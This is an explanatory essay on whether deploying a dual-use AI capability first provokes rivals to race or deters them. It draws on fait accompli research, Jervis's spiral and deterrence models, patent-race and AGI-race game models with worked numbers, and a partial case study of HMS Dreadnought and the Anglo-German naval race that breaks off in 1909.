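# Does deploying a dual-use AI capability first provoke rivals to race, or deter them?

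## What counts as a first move, and how rivals can respond

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software lets a company repair its own programs and lets an intelligence service break into someone else's. When a state or company deploys a powerful dual-use capability before its rivals can, and without asking them, the rivals must decide how to respond. They can accept the new situation and any rules that come with it, race to build the same capability, try to stop the deployer by threats or force, or offer to bargain.

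A large enough lead might persuade rivals that they can't win and should accept the leader's rules, or it might frighten them into a race they would otherwise have avoided. Anyone considering going first has to guess which will happen. There is little evidence from AI so far, and most of it is recent, so the argument relies heavily on international relations research on land seizures, naval buildups and nuclear weapons.

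The first mover is the state or company that first puts a given capability into use, and a rival is a state or company that competes with it and must respond. A secret prototype is not a first move, because it changes nothing for a rival who has not heard of it. A public demonstration falls between a secret prototype and actual use. It proves to everyone that the capability works, which is often the most valuable single fact about it, but it does not settle who may have it. A deployment norm is a rule or practice about who may use a capability, for what, and under what safeguards. A first mover sets such a norm even if it doesn't intend to, since giving the capability to everyone is also a practice.

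A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its abilities lie in its parameters, or "weights", the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and the developer keeps very little practical control over it. In a restricted release, the developer keeps the weights and gives only chosen users access to the model, because of what others could do with it. Competitors can partly get around this through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of someone else's. This lets them copy some of the model's abilities without having its weights.

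### Taking without asking

In political science, a fait accompli is a gain that one side takes unilaterally, leaving the other to accept it or escalate to undo it. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) distinguishes it from brute force and coercion with the example of an armed criminal who meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over (coercion), or grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back (fait accompli). Iraq took Kuwait by brute force in 1990, Germany gained the Sudetenland by coercion in 1938, and Russia took Crimea by fait accompli in 2014.

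The grab leaves the victim fully able to fight, so it works only if the taker seizes little enough that the victim will let it go. The taker doesn't need a credible threat when making the grab, although credibility helps in keeping what was taken. It is always a gamble on how much loss the victim will accept.

States have often gambled on seizing territory by fait accompli. Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only thirteen cases in which a publicly declared threat led a state to cede territory. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports 82 and two from 1945 onward. It also notes that 28 of the 112 land grabs were victims' immediate attempts to retake what they had just lost, which Altman counts separately. That leaves 84 initial seizures, so about one victim in three immediately tried to retake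 the territory.

The comparison supports unilateral action less strongly than it appears to. It covers only successful gains, sorted by how they were made. It omits failed threats, private threats, and cases where a government considered seizing territory but decided against it, so it can't give a success rate for either method. It also doesn't show whether the losing state then built up its military, which is the most important thing to know for a question about racing.

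Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, uses a broader set of 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then sought to occupy large territories; challengers now more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war, according to the summary in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Miscalculated faits accomplis, such as Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982, have still sparked many of the wars since 1945. The book also finds that the motives often involve image, domestic politics and the ambitions of officers. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, had already argued that states more often take territory "to be seen seizing it" than for its material or ethnic value. If AI deployments are at all similar, a rival that assumes every one is part of a strategic plan will sometimes misread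 a product launch.

The tactic works on things other than land. An article in War on the Rocks cites Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which came in one step and without a threat. Nasser took over the running of a canal that other states' shipping depended on. Within months, Britain and France tried to reverse the nationalisation by force and failed.

But AI capabilities differ from Suez and Crimea, which only one party can hold at a time. A laboratory that deploys a flaw-finding model does not stop others from building one. If anything, it encourages them by showing that the effort is worthwhile. A country that loses territory has to fight to get it back, whereas an AI developer's competitor can undo much of its loss by catching up. The first mover's certain gain is a period when only its own side can use the capability.

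Accepting the first mover's rules requires more of a rival than accepting a land grab does. A government can accept the loss of an islet by doing nothing, but a company that has built its own version of a restricted model can accept the restriction only by imposing it on itself, which means turning away customers and losing revenue. A state seizing land can also choose a piece that its victim probably won't fight for. The developer of a general-purpose model has less control over the size of its move, because nobody yet knows everything the model can do.

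### Strength that deters and strength that frightens

Scholars of war have two opposing models of how adversaries respond to strength. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call them the deterrence model and the spiral model, and trace both to Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Both explain war as the result of a government adopting a policy in the mistaken belief that its adversary will comply. In the deterrence model, the government makes concessions or lets its forces run down, and the adversary concludes that nobody will resist and pushes further. In the spiral model, the government arms to discourage attack, which frightens an adversary that wanted only to be safe into arming too. Someone who believes the deterrence model will therefore want to deploy early and openly, while someone who believes the spiral model will expect that to start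 the race.

The spiral grows out of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* notes that even states with compatible goals can end up in competition or at war as a result. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives an example involving railways, a technology with both civilian and military uses. In 1903, British army planners were considering a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. They reasoned that if both Britain and Russia built lines, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. They concluded that it was better to build. They did not mention the possibility that neither empire would build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased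 the analysis.

Jervis sorts such situations using three games from game theory, which differ in how a player ranks four outcomes. In the table below, the player is the rival, 1 is the outcome it likes best, and "arms" means acquiring the capability.

| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side arms | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival arms | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 | 4 |
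| Only the first mover arms | 4 | 4 | 3 |

After a deployment, the outcomes in the top two rows are no longer possible if the first mover will not withdraw what it has released, so the rival chooses between the bottom two. In the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival would rather race than be the only one to hold back. It holds back only in Chicken, where both sides racing is the worst outcome for each.

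This may explain why the record on land is such a poor guide to technology. Retaking an island means fighting, possibly a large war, so the victim's position resembles Chicken. Building one's own version of a model mostly means spending money. Unless the race itself threatens disaster, and the rival believes that it does, the rival's ranking of outcomes is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma and it will race. These rankings can change, though. Jervis stresses how badly a state fares if it holds back and the other does not. A state that can survive being behind need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. American officials disagreed on this point when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would keep its margin of safety even if the Soviets took the lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

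In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, which he divides into questions of cost and timing. The first question is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. If it takes fifty cents, for example, an extra $100 million on one side calls for $50 million on the other, which calls for $25 million in reply, and the additional spending levels off at about $200 million in all. If it takes $1.50, the replies rise to $150 million, then $225 million, and keep growing. The second question is whether striking first brings an advantage. If it does, a crisis is dangerous even between states that would both prefer peace.

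The other condition is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. With dual-use AI, the distinction seems hard to make. Searching a program for flaws looks much the same whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them, so a rival has to judge by who has access to the tool and what they do with it. A developer that gives its model first to the people who maintain important software is partly trying to show that its purpose is defensive, but a rival that isn't given access may conclude otherwise.

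Neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model holds in general. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, observes that governments have stumbled into war both by overestimating an adversary's hostility and by underestimating it, and that a state's intentions may remain unclear even when historians have all the records. The British politicians who appeased Hitler applied something like the spiral model when the deterrence model fitted him better. Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, illustrated the opposite error in 1949 when he told senators that any nation claiming to be the target of the new NATO treaty should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. A government this sure that its peaceful purpose is obvious will take every objection as proof of bad intent. But the objecting state's fear is sometimes justified. Another set of notes on MIT OpenCourseWare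 uses the term "spiral" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, and distinguishes them from conflicts that come from real competition for security. Better explanations of one's intentions can help with the first kind but do much less for the second.

Strength can also fail to deter when a state has a preventive motive, which is an incentive to act now against a rival that it expects to be stronger later. Jervis describes the situation as dangerous when a government thinks it could win today, sees little prospect of a settlement, and expects its military position to get worse. Such a government may attack even without good odds. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. A deployment gives a rival this motive if the rival expects the gap to widen. A rival that expects to have its own copy of the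 capability within the year loses little by waiting. The first mover can also feel pressure to act as its lead runs out.

The first mover might try to reassure rivals by promising to use the capability only in certain ways. The difficulty is credible commitment, which means giving the other side a reason to believe that a promise will hold once breaking it becomes advantageous. Jervis points out in the 1978 article that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, because minds and governments change. He suggests two partial remedies. Inspection relieves present worries and gives warning of trouble, though it cannot guarantee future intentions. Dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones lets each side check the other's conduct at every step and lose little if the other cheats. Both remedies suit things that inspectors can count, but a promise about how a company or a ministry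 will use software is harder to check.

### Four responses and two outcomes

Of the four responses open to a rival, acquiescence is probably the natural one for small states, which can do little else. Great powers acquiesce less often. Jervis notes that statesmen usually resist the growth of a dominant power, and that leading powers often underestimate how strongly others will balance against them. Britain was an exception when it accepted American primacy in the twentieth century, as was the United States when it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons.

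A rival can instead match the capability by building, buying, stealing or distilling it. Altman's 2018 presentation describes a similar response to a territorial seizure. He suggests that if China seized only the largest of the Senkaku Islands, Japan might occupy the smaller vacant ones to avoid both a battle and a humiliation. Answering one fait accompli with another is even easier when the first mover's gain can be copied, and formal models of technology races deal mostly with this case.

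A government can cut off a competitor's supply of chips or cloud computing, sabotage its data centres, or bomb them, or it can threaten to do so. States have used all three kinds of measure against nuclear programmes: sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and Israel's air strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. Sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined state more than they stop it, and either can escalate. Superior power does not make threats reliable. The political scientist Cebul cites a survey by Art and Cronin of fifteen prominent American attempts at coercive diplomacy, which found no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. Some strategists nevertheless want to turn the threat of sabotage into a standing deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

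Rivals can also bargain, and the terms depend on when they do. Before a deployment, the parties can still discuss whether it should go ahead, for what purposes, and after which tests. Afterwards, the first mover already has what it wanted and concedes less, unless the rival is close to having its own version and can offer restraint in return. Either way, someone has to verify the deal, perhaps by inspecting data centres or requiring notice of large training runs, and it is unclear whether that would satisfy governments with this much at stake.

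Rivals can combine these responses, so asking only whether a deployment "provoked" or "deterred" a rival conflates two outcomes that should be tracked separately. The first is whether the rival changed its effort to build the capability. Counter-racing means added effort to match or overtake the first mover, beyond what the rival was already doing. The second is whether the rival changed its position on the rules. Acceptance means that it adopts the first mover's deployment norm or stops contesting it, whether or not it also races. For example, a company that rushes out a competing model but offers it only to the same sort of vetted users has both counter-raced and accepted the norm, while a government that denounces a rival's weapon, demands a ban and builds nothing has done neither.

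Five questions make it possible to compare cases as unlike as a battleship and a chatbot.

1. How soon could the rival copy the capability?
2. What did staying behind threaten?
3. What did accepting the first mover's rules offer?
4. What was the rival already doing?
5. What did it change afterwards?

The time a rival needs to copy the capability determines how long the first mover can use its lead and how desperate the rival becomes while it waits. The danger of staying behind, shown in the bottom row of the table, ranges from lost sales to lost independence. The rules may offer access to the capability, protection against others who have it, or a limit that also binds the first mover, but the value of any such offer depends on the strength of the commitment behind it.

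The last two questions guard against the common error of treating work already under way as a response to the deployment. A rival that unveils its own system three months after the first mover has almost certainly been working on it for longer than that, and the deployment may have changed only the date of the announcement. Evidence of counter-racing has to show a departure from the rival's earlier path, such as a new budget line, a programme that starts or speeds up, or staff moved from other work. A document in which officials give the deployment as their reason is better still. Evidence about rules comes from licences, terms of access, votes on treaties, and protests that a government makes or stops making. It often appears years later, when the rival may have the capability itself and a different view of who should be allowed to use it.

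## What models of technology races predict

Since around 1980, economists have modelled how firms respond to a competitor's lead, mostly through patent races. In a patent race, firms pay for research until one makes a discovery and takes most of the reward. Economists use these models to study whether a firm that falls behind keeps spending or gives up.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed that even a tiny lead can make the follower give up. In their simplest model, two equally efficient firms pay the same running cost for research, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent. One firm started before the other. If the patent is worth enough to repay one firm's research, but not enough for both to keep going until one succeeds, the firm that started later drops out immediately,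 however short the head start.

The reasoning works backwards from a later stage of the race. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile only once a firm has enough experience. The leader will be the first to expect a profit from staying in even against a competitor. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to fund the early stages. It quits even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it will never become the favourite.

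This depends on the leader seeing what the follower is doing, and on the follower being unable to leapfrog (overtake the leader in accumulated knowledge). Fudenberg and colleagues also relaxed these conditions. In one version, each firm can advance one or two steps at a time, two steps cost more than twice as much as one, and neither firm sees the other's latest move until the next period. A follower one step behind may now take two steps, hoping the leader takes only one. A follower two or more steps behind still quits, and the leader slows to one step at a time. A bigger prize makes close competitors fight harder but doesn't bring back a follower two steps behind. As the delay in seeing each other's moves shrinks, a smaller gap is enough to drive the follower out.

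In another version, the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the patentable one, and everyone learns when a firm has made it. A competitor that has done little research of its own then drops out, while one with enough experience may keep racing because a lucky breakthrough could put it ahead. Of these models, this one is the closest to a public deployment, which also shows everyone that the first mover has passed a milestone. A single deployment could therefore discourage rivals that are far behind while close ones keep racing.

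The simplest model also assumes that two firms can't both profit from the race. If they could, a small lead would no longer make the follower drop out. A government that considers a capability essential to its security may well think it worth competing even from behind, so small leads probably discourage great powers less than they discourage firms.

The disk-drive industry provides some evidence about how real followers behave. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that drive manufacturers trailing the leader innovated more. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for internal use and where there were many new entrants. Lerner suggests that competitors' moves may matter less in those conditions, which would be consistent with rivalry driving the result.

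The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI like disk drives?* uses a model by the economist Reinganum to explain why a follower might try harder. A leader that invents a better drive mostly keeps its existing customers, while a trailing firm can take customers from everybody else. Igami found a related effect in data on drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to innovate first, and lower costs than new entrants, but they were reluctant because a new product would reduce sales of their old ones. This reluctance explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between them and the entrants. The pattern doesn't seem to be limited to disk drives, since *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two other studies in which challengers had more incentive to innovate than firms defending a position. Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge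 accumulation* (2003) shows that when a model includes accumulated knowledge, a follower can rationally work harder to catch up under some conditions.

However, drive manufacturers close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry, roughly as the models with leapfrogging predict. A firm that missed one generation of drives could also compete for the next. AI developers have competed in much the same way so far, with each new model opening another round. Lerner's result is therefore a better guide to an ordinary model release than to a capability that would end the competition.

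### A worked example

In these patent races, a firm that quits gets nothing. A rival facing a deployed AI capability may get something for quitting, because the first mover can offer it access or protection in return for accepting the rules. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much such an offer matters.

Suppose that reaching parity with the first mover is worth 100 to the rival. The rival spends 15 to race, whether or not it succeeds, and succeeds with probability q. Accepting the first mover's terms is worth 60, and a rival that races and fails can still accept them. Racing then gives the rival 100q + 60(1 − q) − 15 on average, compared with 60 for accepting immediately, so racing is the better choice only if q is above 0.375. The next table compares this case with an offer worth nothing and with an offer that the rival loses by racing.

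| Terms of acceptance | Racing pays if q is above | Best response at q = 0.2 | Best response at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 60, and a failed racer still gets them | 0.375 | Accept | Race |
| Worth 0 | 0.15 | Race | Race |
| Worth 60, but racing forfeits them | 0.75 | Accept | Accept |

If the capability becomes easier to copy, raising a rival's chance of success (q) from 0.2 to 0.6, a rival with a secure offer races instead of accepting. If the offer is withdrawn, even a rival with a 0.2 chance races. If the offer is conditional on restraint, neither rival races, even the one with a 0.6 chance.

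Conditions on access work only if the first mover can detect racing. For a rival that expects to race in secret and keep its access, the threshold is 0.375 instead of 0.75. The rival must also expect to keep its access if it doesn't race. If it expects to lose access whatever it does, the offer is worth nothing to it and the threshold falls to 0.15.

By the same arithmetic, if being left behind would harm the rival, at a value of −50 whether or not it had raced, racing is worthwhile at any q above 0.10. An unconditional offer worth 85 would remove any reason to race, even if success were certain. Restricting the rival's supply of chips might double the cost of racing to 30, which would raise the threshold for a rival with a secure offer from 0.375 to 0.75. But if the restrictions also convinced the rival that it could never rely on the first mover's terms, they would make racing more attractive.

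### When racing puts everyone at risk

The example leaves out the possibility that racing causes a disaster. That risk is central to formal models of competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and over superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human abilities. These models generally end when somebody builds or deploys the system, so they explain why states race when they expect someone to go first better than they explain what a rival does afterwards.

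Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early and influential model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, teams compete to build advanced AI, and each team chooses how much care to take. The key assumption is that care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down, so competition pushes teams to skimp on safety. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, explain that the risk of disaster depends on the teams' research capability, their enmity towards each other, and what they know. They add that the model doesn't explain why teams invest in the race to begin with.

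More information can make a race more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman identified, that teams can know too much about a rival's progress. A team that learns it is level with its rival also learns that skipping a precaution could decide the race. But Abraham and colleagues cite a study of information in technology races between states (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) as showing that changes in what competitors know can promote cooperation. Greater openness therefore has no fixed effect. In the patent models it made a distant follower give up, but it can make close competitors less careful by removing their doubt about where they stand.

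Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ask whether two countries would choose to race at all. Each country picks a baseline or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff of B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse, and conflict between great powers.

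A country that accelerates while the other holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, but causes both countries to lose c. Suppose coming first is worth A = 100, coming second is worth B = 20, and the slower country wins with probability x = 0.25. The gain is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table shows what one country can expect if c is 10, which is less than this gain, or 30, which is more.

| Choices | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Payoff if the shared cost is 30 |
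|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the other country accelerates | 30 | 10 |

With a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 if both had held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help much, because each country would gain by breaking it. With a cost of 30, they are in a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the Stag Hunt. Each country now does best by holding back if the other holds back, but still does best by accelerating if the other accelerates. Both want the same outcome but have to convince each other of that. Verification can be enough to solve a trust dilemma, but solving a one-off prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argue that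 the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

In this model, a country whose rival is already accelerating faces the same shared danger whether or not it accelerates too. However large that danger is, the country has reason to accelerate because doing so improves its chance of coming first. Two countries may decide not to start a race because of the danger, but once they are racing, it gives neither a reason to drop out alone.

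Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat can keep both countries from accelerating, as long as both earn more when they hold back than when they both accelerate. When AGI seems close, those future earnings count for less and the temptation to accelerate grows. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other has started to race.

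### Deploying first despite the danger

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion by starting later, when two states are already racing and must decide whether to deploy AGI. The state that deploys pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe and gives its owner a benefit of V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

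- for the state that deploys, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other state, −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever V is above I/π, no matter how large D is.

Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, and the system has an even chance of being safe. If V is 60, the state that deploys expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50. Each would prefer to be the one that deploys, even though deployment makes both worse off. A state would deploy in order to get in first at any V above 20, but deployment has a positive expected value for it only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If the catastrophe costs 200 instead, the lower threshold stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 220. A worse disaster therefore gives states more situations in which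 they will deploy at an expected loss. (Tan's formal statement of this result subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the formulas for the thresholds support it.)

The conclusion depends mostly on Tan's assumption that restraint by one state won't produce restraint by the other. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. In the AGI model, a state that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe because its rival deploys instead. If the rival waited too, the state would lose nothing instead of 30, and deploying would make no sense.

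The danger can even become a reason to go first if a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose that, in the example, a state gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 40% chance. Going first then reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10, which is enough to offset the whole investment, so the state would deploy even if the benefit V were close to zero. A larger potential disaster would strengthen its reason to go first. Tan therefore expects that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, wouldn't stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

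Tan proposes two ways of changing these incentives. The first is to require anyone who wants to deploy to post a bond, which they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the model, the penalty must equal 2D to align deployment with both states' interests, and Tan accepts that nobody could post a bond large enough to cover global ruin. Smaller penalties would still raise the threshold for deploying. The second is to promise the other side a share of the benefits, which would have to be about 45% with the numbers above. This resembles the generous terms of acceptance in the worked example, but here the promise also gives the first mover less reason to hurry.

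In Tan's account, inspections calm a leader that can confirm its rival is far behind. But a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out its own unfinished system. In the patent models, a follower in this position gives up, but Tan's follower keeps racing because it expects to lose its independence if it is defeated and can still deploy an unsafe system.

As evidence, Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. This is weak support, because governments that didn't believe the warnings would have done the same, and so would governments in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

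### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues argue that states could want a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. In their model, two states, one of which may be ahead, each choose to race or to pause for maximum safety. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that the surveys are very uncertain. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be larger than 1.

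The result depends on C, on how much the winner gains over the loser, on the size of the lead, and on how uncertain the technology is. There are four possibilities:

- In "Preemption", both states race.
- In "Trust", each state will pause if it expects the other to pause.
- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
- In "Subversion", the state in front pauses and the one behind races.

When neither state is ahead, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low, the formulas give "Preemption" for values of C up to about 1.6 and "Trust" from there to about 8.9. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if its rival raced. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also makes pausing easier to justify, because neither side can be confident that it would win by sprinting.

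A first mover with a lead can't assume that its rival will match its restraint. Suppose that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, so C is 2. Two evenly matched states are then in "Trust" and could agree to pause. But if one of them has a 90% chance of winning when neither cuts corners, the formulas put them in "Subversion". The leader is willing to pause because it will probably win anyway. The laggard accepts the risk of racing because, if the leader pauses, racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%.

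Roussel and colleagues then claim that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since. These show that concern has spread, but not what governments would give up to avoid the danger, since a government can sign a declaration and fund an institute while continuing to race. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is safe.

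### Why the models disagree

The models of AI races support different advice mainly because they assume different things about what a state achieves by holding back. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full harm if either one accelerates. Restraint is worthwhile only if the other country is restrained too, so a large enough danger produces a trust dilemma. Tan's model leaves out the possibility that both states wait, so the danger can't deter either of them. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win the race and avoid the catastrophe. Its restraint makes the world safer even if its rival is racing, so it may pause alone if the danger is very great.

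The effect of a lead depends on similar modeling choices. In the simplest patent race, the follower gives up because research is expensive and quitting carries no further penalty. The laggard in "Subversion" races because research is free in the model and losing would leave it subordinate to the winner. Real rivals usually face both research costs and some harm from losing. A software company with a small budget and a tolerable offer from the leader is closer to the follower in the patent race, while a great power that expects to lose its independence if it loses the race is closer to the laggard in "Subversion".

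## The battleship HMS Dreadnought, 1905 to 1913

Germany faced high costs and a serious fear of losing in its naval race with Britain before the First World War. It raced for several years and then partly gave up. Popular accounts often begin with HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship that entered service in December 1906 and made all earlier battleships look obsolete. In these accounts, Britain moved first and provoked Germany to race.

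### What the ship changed

A typical earlier battleship had four 12-inch guns and many smaller ones, according to an encyclopedia entry by Abbatiello. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to either side. Better gunnery had led navies to expect battles at around 6,000 yards. At that distance, gunners corrected their aim by watching where their shells splashed, and splashes from the smaller guns made it hard to see where the big shells had landed. A ship whose main guns were all the same size avoided this problem.

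Dreadnought was also the first large warship with steam turbines. They gave it a speed of 21 knots, which made it the fastest battleship in the world and helped its captain choose the range at which to fight. Older battleships couldn't match its firepower at long range and were too slow to catch it and use their smaller guns.

*Dreadnought* devalued every existing battleship, and Britain had the most of them. Abbatiello notes that contemporaries and historians have criticised Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, for throwing away the country's lead. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, agrees that the new type removed Britain's advantage and gave Germany an opening. Germany could now try to overtake Britain without first closing the gap in older ships.

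### Why Britain moved first

Britain's lead in older battleships would probably have disappeared even if Britain had not built Dreadnought first, because other navies were working towards the same kind of ship. The Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti published the idea in 1903. Japan began building the Satsuma five months before Britain began Dreadnought, and planned to give it twelve 12-inch guns, but a shortage left it with only four. The United States started designing its own version in 1904 and ordered two ships in March 1906.

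Britain also expected to win if the race started again. At the turn of the century, British yards built warships faster and in greater numbers than anyone else's, as Seligmann explains in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. If a rival ordered more ships, Britain could order more still and probably finish them first. Dreadnought itself entered service only fourteen months after building began.

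Fisher had become head of the navy in 1904 by promising savings. Ross argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that he wanted a new strategy based on submarines and armoured cruisers, and that Dreadnought was a "technology demonstrator" for qualities that would make battleships unnecessary. If so, the ship had the opposite effect, since other navies saw a better battleship and built their own.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval programme, suspected a more hostile motive. In *England and the German Fleet*, Tirpitz (1920) claimed that the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, expected Germany to be unable to get such large ships through its canal between the Baltic and the North Sea. The canal was in fact too small, but Tirpitz was defending his own record after a lost war, so his claim is poor evidence of British intentions.

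### Germany's first response

Germany had to pay for widening the Kiel Canal as well as for the new ships. According to the course reading *HMS Dreadnought*, the canal work began in 1907 and lasted until the summer of 1914. Germany also began building its first four dreadnoughts, as the new type of ship came to be called, in 1907. The first entered service in 1909, nearly three years after HMS Dreadnought. The four German ships still had piston engines and a designed speed of 19 knots, which made them slower than the British ship.

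Two navy laws set the rate at which Germany built large ships. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, explains that the 1906 law brought the new types into the existing programme, at three large ships a year. Sandhaus reports that it also raised the planned number of large cruisers from 14 to 20. The 1908 law increased the rate to four large ships a year for the next four years. The German naval budget rose 62% between 1906 and 1909, from 259 million marks to 419 million.

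### Did the ship cause the race?

Germany committed to a large battle fleet years before Britain designed Dreadnought. Its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 started the expansion, and the second provided for 38 battleships. Germany planned to have two capital ships (the largest fighting ships) for every three British ones. In a draft memo from February 1900, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images as *The "Risk Fleet"*, the German naval office already treated Britain as the opponent. It reasoned that Germany could not seriously damage British trade with cruisers, because Britain had far more ships and bases overseas. Tirpitz instead wanted a battle fleet strong enough to make the Royal Navy afraid to engage it.

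Dreadnought therefore can't have started German naval expansion, but it may have provoked some racing in response. Germany's faster building rate, bigger budget and canal works all departed from its earlier path. Attributing them entirely to the ship would overstate its effect, because part of the budget increase came from the higher price of each new ship, and Germany would soon have faced American and Japanese ships of the same type even if Britain had waited. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that Dreadnought brought forward an expensive new round of a contest that had already begun.

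Historians also disagree about whether Britain was aiming at Germany. In an older view, German expansion had shaped British naval thinking since 1900. Revisionists such as Nicholas Lambert and Jon Sumida argue that France and Russia remained the Royal Navy's main concern until about 1906, and that Fisher directed his reforms at them. Bönker likewise finds that German shipbuilding became a primary factor in British decisions only after Germany's naval laws of 1906 and 1908, by which time Japan had destroyed Russian sea power and Britain had improved its relations with France and Russia.

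Seligmann's *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* challenges the revisionists with evidence that British officers thought little of the French and Russian fleets. In 1900 the director of naval intelligence called the Russian navy "an artificial production" that could not survive a long struggle at sea. British attachés reported that French ministers kept cancelling their predecessors' building plans. Seligmann concludes that this low opinion left the Admiralty free to worry about Germany. That makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that Fisher designed Dreadnought with Germany in mind.

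The dispute matters more for judging Britain's motives than for explaining Germany's reaction. German planners had to deal with the ship whoever it was meant for, and Tirpitz later listed it among a series of British threats.

### The scare of 1909

Britain soon became less confident that it could outbuild any rival. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence estimated that Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year, whereas the Admiralty had put Britain's maximum at six. That autumn, the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had already placed contracts for two ships that it wasn't due to order until April 1909.

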